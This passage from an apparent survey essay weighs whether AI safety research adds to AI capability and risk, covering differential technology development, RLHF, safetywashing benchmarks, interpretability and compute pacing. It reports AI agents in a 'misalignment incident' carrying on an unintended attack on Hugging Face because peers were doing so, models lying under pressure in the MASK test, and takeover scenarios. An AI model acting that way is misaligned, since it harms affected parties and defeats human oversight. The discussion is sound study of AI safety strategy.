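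This makes the hypothesis more useful because people can then ask whether a particular discovery or institution makes the world more or less vulnerable, though it doesn't give them a way to measure the answer. Nielsen thinks people's views depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce violent surprises, while economists have less sense of what undiscovered possibilities matter may hold. That may explain why experts disagree, but it doesn't show who is right.

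### Does understanding always work both ways?

Nielsen concedes that his dial does not describe nuclear weapons, although they are his best-known example of a dangerous use. A bomb's runaway chain reaction differs in kind from a reactor's steady one, and turning a power reactor up too far may wreck it but will not make it an atomic bomb. Reactors and bombs are still closely linked, but through shared physics and materials, including the plutonium that reactors can make.

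Some knowledge is of almost no use for causing harm. The discovery that lemon juice prevents scurvy let sailors save many lives and gave their enemies almost nothing. Nielsen's claim is about deep and wide-ranging understanding, so a narrow finding like this one does not refute it. But much safety research is narrow too, so a critic who argues that a particular finding adds to the danger would have to say what harm it makes easier.

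Nielsen also accepts that we can't determine by logic alone whether deeper understanding does more good than harm. That is an empirical question about our universe, and he thinks the evidence so far shows good and harm thoroughly mixed. His account of the past four centuries is fairly encouraging. He notes that while science gave individuals far more power, violence between people declined and life became safer in most ways, which he credits to better norms and institutions. He writes elsewhere that if someone in 5000 BCE had heard that people would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, widespread destruction would have seemed the only possible outcome.

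He doubts that this record will hold because institutions change slowly, and superintelligence could uncover new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have. That worry is reasonable, but it makes much of the argument depend on speed. If discoveries came slowly enough for institutions to adapt, deep understanding could remain dual use without leading to catastrophe.

### Could an aligned superintelligence prevent the danger?

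When someone reposted Nielsen's essay on LessWrong, several readers replied that he had underrated alignment. One suggested training AI on a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The reader argued that a superintelligence should be able to recognise such technologies, because people have often seen the danger early. Szilard conceived of the chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists already warn about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise.

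Another reader thought that most defences only buy time, and that an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting solution. But this reader expected that it would have to dissolve existing governments, which would resist. Someone else proposed telling the superintelligence to preserve existing institutions and to intervene only against existential or near-existential risks.

Nielsen doubts that good behaviour in one system would be enough, because other people would build their own systems with different aims. The exception would be if a single organisation rose to "totalitarian dominance" with an aligned superintelligence. His colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that if one system dominates the rest, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that companies will supply plenty of it.

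A superintelligence that stopped everyone else from making dangerous inventions would be doing the job Bostrom gives to policing and global governance. Refusing to help with such inventions is much easier, but it protects people only from those who have no other system to ask. The readers' proposal might work, but it would need extremely reliable alignment and some way to decide who gives the system its instructions.

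A LessWrong reader of Nielsen's essay agreed that the danger does not depend on whether people can control a superintelligence, but argued that the best response does. If control is possible, companies and countries should coordinate how they develop superintelligence, and if it is not, they may need to pause. This seems right, and it is a reason to do at least enough alignment research to find out whether control is possible.

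### The dangers of knowing too little

In several of Nielsen's own examples, people knew enough to make something but not enough to foresee what it would do. The inventors of asbestos products and of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, meant to help people and did not foresee the harm. In 1954 American scientists misjudged how one ingredient of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would behave, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as they expected. More research might have prevented some of the damage in these cases, but earlier research had also made the hydrogen bomb possible.

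Bostrom notes that a civilisation may need advanced technology to survive some natural threats, such as a large meteor, and that people now dying of old age or disease also lose out when progress slows. He thinks technological risks are probably greater than natural ones, at least where humanity's survival is at stake. But he rejects stopping all invention, because a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. If science had stopped in 1900, the world would have no nuclear weapons, but it would also have no antibiotics and no way to deflect an asteroid.

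## The view that protective knowledge can come first

Bostrom rejects a ban on all invention but thinks people can influence the order in which inventions arrive. In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For instance, a new way of engineering viruses would do less harm if good vaccines and virus detectors already existed.

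### Changing the order of invention

Bostrom doubted that governments could completely ban a profitable technology that needed no rare materials or large factories. He thought they had more influence over when technologies were developed. In biotechnology, he wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks this undervalues bans. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also suggests that public opposition has stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

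*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments, companies and research funders. It describes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as when engineers fitted nuclear weapons with locks that need a code. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal-fired power station.

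The principle works only if someone can foresee what the technologies will do and change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. One of them, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, gives examples of foresight succeeding and failing in a later chapter. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But in the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

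Early buyers can bring forward a substitute for a dangerous technology by years. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of solar power, where the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price by almost 90 per cent. Speeding up a protective technology also takes less agreement than holding back a dangerous one, because one willing funder may be enough to start the work, while holding a technology back requires everyone who could develop it to refrain.

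Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so cryptographers developed replacement standards before anyone had built such a machine. This work has since proved useful against another threat. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the replacement standards were unaffected. People still have to switch to those standards, but don't have to develop them first.

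### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He says the "d" can also stand for "decentralised", "democratic" or "differential".

Buterin cares about who controls the protection. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance, which a government could use against its own citizens. Buterin prefers defences that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, more secure software, and systems that let social media users correct misleading posts. He argues that freedom survives more easily where defence is easier than attack, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

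These defences would be useful against many attackers, but it is hard to see how air filters and secure software would contain a superintelligence. Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough if such systems arrive soon. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested making people legally liable for harm done by AI. If liability was too weak, he favoured having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would slow the dangerous technology, which is also part of Bostrom's original proposal.

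### Telling protection from danger

All three versions depend on people being able to tell protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge and develop the two at different speeds. Nielsen doubts that they can do so reliably. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks defensive. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who uses it to protect his own side. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive.

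In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He accepted that it was dangerous, but thought people would have to face the danger eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help them build defences against tiny self-copying machines. Nielsen objects that it might help the attackers more. He suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether opinions just depend on which danger people are discussing at the time. But he has gradually come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop enough protective technology. He recommends that independent assessors regularly reconsider which work counts as protective.

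The two kinds of knowledge don't have to be completely separate. Suppose a dangerous technology and the protection against it each need 100 units of research. Researchers complete 10 units a year on the technology and 5 on the protection, so the technology arrives after ten years and the protection after twenty. A funder then pays for another 10 units a year of protective research.

| Share of the new research that also advances the danger | Danger arrives after | Protection arrives after |
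|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| Half | 6.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Four fifths | 5.6 years | 6.7 years |

In the worst of these cases, people are exposed to the danger for about one year instead of ten, but the danger arrives more than four years sooner. Whether that is an improvement depends on what else they could have done with those four years, such as negotiating a treaty. Protective research can therefore be worth doing even if much of it leaks, especially when protection is far behind.

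Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict. AI is a general-purpose technology, but he considers it very clear that the aim should be to find a way to make powerful AI safe before it arrives. The difficulty is knowing which research would help with this without also making AI more powerful.

### Training on human feedback

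Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began largely as safety research. People compare pairs of answers from an AI model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method lets people teach a goal they can recognise but can't write down as a formula. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, led a 2017 paper that demonstrated it. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

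The method also made language models much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Raters preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback.

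Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued mainly that researchers need a basic solution before they can make much progress on harder problems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* gives debate as an example of the more advanced methods he had in mind. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question that would otherwise be too difficult.

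Christiano also denied that RLHF had done much to make AI profitable. Training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well, he wrote, and cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but by then other people would have adopted it anyway. Without RLHF, he wrote, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden change. He did not claim that all research on RLHF was good for safety.

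One reader of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The reader attributed most of that success to RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Someone replied that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier safety work.

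The $10 billion is a guess, and it probably gives RLHF too much credit. OpenAI had been selling programmers access to models trained to follow instructions since January 2022, without causing nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT, which was free and which anyone could use by typing into a box. Still, the experiment with GPT-3 makes it hard to believe that RLHF added little commercial value.

Christiano's better argument is that others would have developed RLHF anyway, but this reduces his credit as well as his blame. If Schulman's team would have produced it a year later, the safety researchers brought both its benefits and its harms forward by a year. The work was then worthwhile only if researchers used that year to make enough progress on the harder problems to outweigh a year's faster commercial growth. Nobody has measured either effect. The case does show that one method can make a model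 both better behaved and more profitable, which is a problem for any plan that depends on separating protective research from dangerous research in advance.

### Safety tests that measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests of AI safety, measured anything besides general ability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

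Next they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means the most capable models are the least safe. The figures here are rounded.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation of safety with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accuracy and suitable confidence together | Above 0.9 |
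| ETHICS | Judgements about everyday moral situations | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 0.8 |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.2 |
| WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.9 |

Two of these benchmarks show how capability can affect a safety score. Suppose one model is 60 per cent sure of each answer and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another is 95 per cent sure and right 95 per cent of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first model scores 0.24 and the second about 0.05, where lower is better, so the second looks safer only because it knows more.

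Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models get bigger, a company can report a better score without having done any safety research. They recommended that safety researchers work on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

The correlations don't show that safety research makes models more capable, because more training can raise both a model's capability and its safety scores. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, since a model that avoids falsehoods is useful however it learned to do so. To find out whether safety work raises capability, researchers would have to apply a safety method to some copies of a model and compare them with the rest. The GPT-3 experiment came closer to this, although its raters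 judged helpfulness rather than general ability.

A later test, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), separated honesty from capability by measuring it differently. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed. They then put the models under pressure to lie, for example by giving them the job of defending a company, and checked whether their answers contradicted those beliefs. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. This supports differential development in one respect, because it identifies a protective property that ordinary progress wasn't providing.

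### Has interpretability made AI more capable?

Interpretability looks easier than RLHF to separate from capability, since researchers can study a model without changing it. But understanding why a design works may help people improve it.

The best-known example began with "induction heads", which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. These parts of a language model find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it then will come next. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model continue "Mrs" with "Dalloway".

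At the time, some researchers were trying to replace attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back over earlier text, because it requires a lot of computation when the text is long. Their alternatives required less but predicted language less well. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tested these alternatives on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, and found that the models were bad at recalling earlier words. The researchers designed a component to fix this. A model that combined it with two layers of attention beat a standard model by 1.0 points of perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki later proposed for safety standards.

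Interpretability clearly contributed something, but how much is uncertain. Researchers had used similar memory tests years before anyone described induction heads, and Fu and colleagues might have found the weakness without knowing about those heads. Companies have since sold models that mix attention with related components, though most leading models of the next few years still used attention throughout.

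Interpretability can also improve a model directly. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found directions in a model's internal activity that were associated with true answers, and shifted the activity along them as the model answered. The model's score for truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. That could count as a gain in safety or in capability, since customers also want true answers. Interpretability could increase the use of AI too, if it reassured the cautious businesses that Amodei describes.

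These effects are modest compared with those of RLHF. Much interpretability research explains something a model already does and gives developers no obvious way to improve it. But future findings may not be as harmless, because a better understanding of how models learn could help developers train them more cheaply. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, propose deciding case by case. Researchers would first show a small trusted group any work with a high potential to improve capabilities, and publish the rest widely. This is sensible, but it relies on researchers to recognise the risky findings, and the inventors of a method often can't predict how others will use it.

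### How much of capability is insight?

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better ways of designing and training models, rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

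Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Much of the difference came from the second stage, reinforcement learning. Developers also use that stage to make models honest and harmless, so a better method of reinforcement learning might improve both capability and safety.

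This matters for anyone who hopes to share knowledge while controlling equipment, as governments have done with nuclear physics and bomb materials. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), discusses Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make algorithmic advances public. The plan assumes that governments could monitor every group of computers powerful enough to use those advances dangerously. That assumption fails sooner if better algorithms let smaller groups of computers do the same job. Another commenter replied that Kaplan had written "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have needed more computing power.

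Insight also depends on computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for research. In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 per cent, while doubling both doubles the rate. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A government that limited computing power would slow the discovery of new algorithms, even if it couldn't stop people from using existing ones.

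Kaplan's statement is good evidence that knowledge about AI can itself be capability. It is weaker evidence against safety research, because he doesn't attribute the progress to safety researchers, and thousands of other people are paid to make models more capable. But even a measure meant for safety can help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's scores showed its rivals more clearly where the company stood. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify publishing them.

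Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose controlling the speeds of capabilities research and safety research through their shares of computing power. AI companies would disclose how they use their computers, independent auditors would check these disclosures, and the companies would move computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In one hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, and other research rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

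Their example also suggests how much leakage matters. If a company spent 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities and 4 per cent on other research, doubling the other research would increase the total effort on capabilities by about 6 per cent, even if all the extra work helped capabilities as much as ordinary capabilities research does. Christiano made a similar point in 2023, when he argued that safety researchers were too few to account for much of AI's progress. But a few findings may matter far more than the average, as RLHF probably did.

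Companies would also have a strong reason to label capabilities research as safety research. The proposal's supplement on auditing estimates that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even with that incentive. Those checks would catch a company that mislabelled its work, but would be less useful when nobody yet knew what the work would lead to. In 2017, for example, an honest auditor would probably have classified Christiano's backflipping robot as safety research.

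## The view that more technical knowledge of AI now adds little safety

Larsen and Dean want to move computing power into safety research because they expect this to make people safer. Other writers, many of them just as worried about AI, doubt it. Some think another year of research would achieve little, and others think it would do harm. Their reasons are very different, so a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

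### Diminishing, zero and negative returns

Suppose misalignment has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, and all other dangers from AI together have a 20 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so the total risk is 28 per cent. Suppose researchers then work only on misalignment.

| Effect of the research | Misalignment | Everything else | Total risk |
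|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Halves misalignment risk | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Halves it again | 2.5% | 20% | 22% |
| Removes it | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Halves it once but raises the other risk | 5% | 25% | 28.75% |

The first halving cuts the total by 4 percentage points and the second by only 2, so returns diminish even if each halving takes the same amount of work. However much the researchers learn about misalignment, they can't get the total below 20 per cent.

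A new safeguard adds no safety when it catches nothing that earlier ones missed. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If they miss the same models, together they still miss one in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment techniques and finds that many plausibly share ways of failing. For example, all but one of them may produce good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

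In the last row of the table, returns are negative because the research has halved one risk but raised the other enough to leave people worse off than at the start. The benefit disappears once the other risk passes about 24.2 per cent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the worst kinds of misuse require a fairly well-aligned system, because an aspiring dictator can't use a powerful AI system that ignores his orders. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely, which is close to Nielsen's worry about obedient systems. But they argue that some approaches to alignment need not have this effect, and that good governance could reduce the danger.

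Nobody knows how large the effect is, and the rise to 25 per cent is only an illustration. People who warn about the effect don't necessarily want the research to stop. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that alignment methods are open to deliberate misuse. They still want the research to continue, because models without safeguards could be much easier for criminals and terrorists to use, and because misalignment will matter more as people supervise AI systems less.

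### Institutions and incentives

Stephen Casper (2025) argues in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that nuclear technology already does what its users want, reliably producing energy or destroying cities as they choose. He attributes the remaining danger of nuclear war to human institutions, and expects the same with AI. He thinks alignment would be enough only if the people in control of AI were reliably responsible and well-meaning, and if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems. He would rather strengthen governments' ability to oversee AI, make companies more accountable and prepare for disasters.

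*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is mainly about the combined effects of many AI agents. One agent filing a comment with a public office does no harm, but agents filing comments for thousands of people could overwhelm an office that has always relied on comments taking time to write. Großmann also describes an experiment with organisations of AI agents, built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic gives it. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics.

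As Großmann acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with. It is also an example of technical research finding a danger people might otherwise have missed. It supports studying groups of AI systems as well as single models, but gives no reason to study AI less.

Casper's critics answered that good institutions need something to enforce. One commenter on his essay compared alignment to BSL-4, the highest level of laboratory containment for dangerous germs. The commenter argued that BSL-4 was worth inventing even though some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses with much weaker precautions. On this view, some people should develop good containment and others should persuade laboratories to use it. Casper agreed that it was good to have BSL-4, but he complained that the leading AI companies put more effort into alignment than its usefulness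 justified.

In the same discussion he gave a more controversial reason, that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. If he is right, and the misalignment risk in the example is really 1 per cent, removing it would lower the total only from 20.8 to 20 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, removing it would lower the total by ten times as much.

The Hugging Face attack, which happened after Casper wrote, counts against the lower figure. Großmann cites an investigation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called the attack a "misalignment incident". Agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were already doing it.

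The example also shows that better institutions make alignment research more valuable, and vice versa. Removing a 10 per cent misalignment risk raises civilisation's chance of survival by 8 percentage points when the other risks come to 20 per cent, but by only 4 when they come to 60 per cent, because civilisation is then more likely to end some other way. The two kinds of work still compete for money and staff, and Casper's complaint about proportion is strongest on this point.

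In *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), Michael Dickens lists problems that would remain if alignment succeeded, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of their future. He doubts that ordinary research can solve them all if transformative AI arrives within a decade, since philosophers have made very little progress on some comparable questions in 300 years. On balance he favours pausing AI development, though he is unsure whether a pause is achievable or would help.

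One reader replied that a superintelligence with good values would probably solve the remaining problems itself. Dickens answered that people use "alignment" to mean either an AI that works out what is right and does it or an AI that does what people want. He thinks almost everyone is working on the second, which wouldn't solve these problems because people often don't want the right thing. As an example, he writes that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

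Even so, an obedient system could help people with hard questions if they asked it to. Dickens considers a plan in which people build human-level AI, then use it to work on the other problems before going further. That plan would work only if alignment research succeeded first.

### Problems that leaders can already see

Casper thinks companies may ignore good safety methods. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, assumes nearly the opposite, that leaders will hold back an AI system while it has a serious problem they understand. He calls such problems "legible". One example is a model that helps people build biological weapons on request. Other problems are "illegible" because they are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, and leaders may release a system without noticing them.

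Dai concludes that solving legible problems does little to prevent extinction and may do harm, because it leads companies to release very powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to deal with the illegible problems.

Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has fixed a fault everyone can see, which will take its staff four years. The system also has a hidden fault that a few outside researchers will need five years to fix, so people will be exposed to it for one year. If more researchers join the company and halve the time needed to fix the visible fault, the company will release the system after two years and people will be exposed to the hidden fault for three. If the new researchers instead work on the hidden fault and fix it within three years, the fix will be ready before the release.

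But a company that can't see a problem has little reason to use a solution to it. This is partly why Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Several readers on LessWrong doubted that leaders wait for anything. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their systems regardless of visible faults, fixing a fault makes a system safer without hastening its release. Another reader argued that Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how Claude should behave was mediocre, so improving the document should reduce risk without bringing the model's release forward.

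Dai replied that his argument could be restated to cover only the problems that would delay a release. That version is easier to defend but much narrower, because researchers would have to know which problems those are. A company might delay a release by a month because its model insults customers, but might not delay it at all over ambiguous evidence that the model is hiding its aims.

Visible problems can also be easier to solve. One reader argued that the best time for safety research is probably just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can reproduce the problems in experiments. Dai himself mentions a version of Christiano's defence of RLHF, that people may have to solve a visible problem before a less visible one. He answers that researchers should consider whether working on even less visible problems would be more valuable.

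Dai's argument counts more against fixing some problems than against understanding them. If Amodei's "brain scan" showed politicians and executives that a model was deceiving people, it would make a hidden problem legible to them, which Dai regards as extremely valuable. Fixing the deception afterward might be less valuable, or even harmful, if other problems stayed hidden. Dai therefore advises researchers to be ready to move on once leaders understand a problem, although people who have spent years on one may find that hard.

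### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that careful companies will adopt new safeguards while reckless ones ignore them. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster.

The essay has four premises. Companies with better AI improve it faster, because it attracts investment and helps them build the next version. Careful companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones, since tests take computing power and a failed test may mean retraining a model. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Without strong laws, careful companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend than reckless companies will. If all four are true, safety research could put reckless companies in the lead.

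For instance, two companies might start with equally capable models and each double their models' abilities, on some measure, every twelve months. If one company then adds safeguards that lengthen its doubling time to fifteen months, its models would be about 5.3 times as capable after three years as at the start, while the reckless company's would be 8 times as capable. Extra investment and AI-assisted research would widen the gap.

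The essay argues that when regulation is weak, strong research could be worse than weak research, because careful companies still have a reasonable chance of leading if research is weak. Strong research with strong regulation would be best, since everyone would have to adopt the safeguards. The essay therefore recommends more money for lobbying and policy, preferably without cutting research.

Its author considers the second premise perhaps the weakest. Caution can be expensive. After Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which, according to the essay, prevents federal contractors from using its products. But the cost of caution has not so far stopped Anthropic, which advertises its caution, from leading. The essay accepts that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety,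 and Karpf complained that Anthropic was winning the race. Either Anthropic's safeguards have been fairly cheap, or they have attracted enough customers and staff to make up for their cost.

The essay lists several other ways it could be wrong. Even the worst companies might adopt some safeguards, and business customers might prefer a supplier that doesn't leak their data. A reckless company might also suffer a failure that sets it back further than testing would have, although a misaligned system might hide the problem until it was too late.

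Research could help most here by making safeguards cheaper, since reckless companies reject them largely because of the cost. A study that halves the cost of an existing test could narrow the gap between the safeguards known to be needed and those companies use, though a study that shows the need for another expensive test might widen it. Safeguards have plenty of room to get cheaper. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the two strategies with the fewest known ways to fail also have a high "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. Leading companies probably won't accept it for fear of falling behind.

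As with RLHF, though, a method cheap and attractive enough for reckless companies to adopt may also help them move faster. Legislation avoids uneven adoption even when the method isn't profitable, but it requires technical knowledge, because regulators have to decide what to test and how to tell whether a company has passed.

### Will the research finish in time?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, once had more faith in research. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. It began a new research programme in 2017, but in 2020 its researcher Nate Soares said the programme had "largely failed".

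In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research and hoped for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. On its website, MIRI now says that alignment "is not on track to be solved" before companies build such systems.

If each finding removes part of the danger, safety research can be useful even if it is unfinished by a deadline. But if safety requires one crucial insight, stopping just before it may leave people almost as exposed as before. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that safety accumulates, and measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the monthly risk of people losing control of AI.

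In Gan's main scenario, the most powerful model would pose about 57 times the risk allowed by a proposed limit unless researchers found ways to protect against it. To meet the limit, they would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the limit would take about 17. The company has at most 30 months, consisting of 18 months of normal development and a 12-month delay before a rival might catch up.

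If safety research is only 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the research takes all 30 months and leaves no computing power for developing the model. If it is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, it takes nearly six years. Gan bases the productivity figure on judgements by the AI Futures Project, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of research removes.

MIRI thinks most alignment research avoids the central difficulties, which implies that more of the same research would add very little safety. More time would then help only if researchers also changed what they worked on. But MIRI still wants people to understand AI far better, and would keep development halted until they do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has also proposed a long delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040.

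Lisa Thiergart of MIRI criticized its change of strategy in a footnote to the update. She argued that research remained the institute's greatest strength in the longer run, and she wanted more technical work that could support safety standards, including work on which measurements regulators should use. Such research can be useful before anyone has solved alignment.

A commenter on the update thought people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed carried light, before Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary. If the commenter is right, slow progress on alignment so far is weak evidence about future progress.

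This is a fair warning against extrapolating from a small field. But Einstein's success is famous because it happened, and nobody keeps an equally good list of problems for which no such insight came. Ten years may also be too long. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving said in an interview recorded in June 2026 that superintelligence might be only two or three years away (summarised by Reed, 2026, for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*). He thought the companies may have workable plans for alignment, but that nobody has strong evidence they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

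*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that there may be no decisive evidence until such systems exist. Bostrom uses a similar idea to argue for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he expects safety research to advance quickly once researchers have a highly capable system to study, and then to slow down. He therefore argues that developers should move quickly until they have that system, then pause for perhaps weeks or months before deploying it.

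If Bostrom is right, the slow progress that discourages MIRI is a poor guide to how fast research will go later. But research done now would also be worth less than research done during the pause, and people would have to keep the new system under control while they studied it. His calculations mainly cover people alive today, many of whom would die of illness or old age if superintelligence came late. People who also care about future generations have reason to wait longer.

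### A fall from higher up

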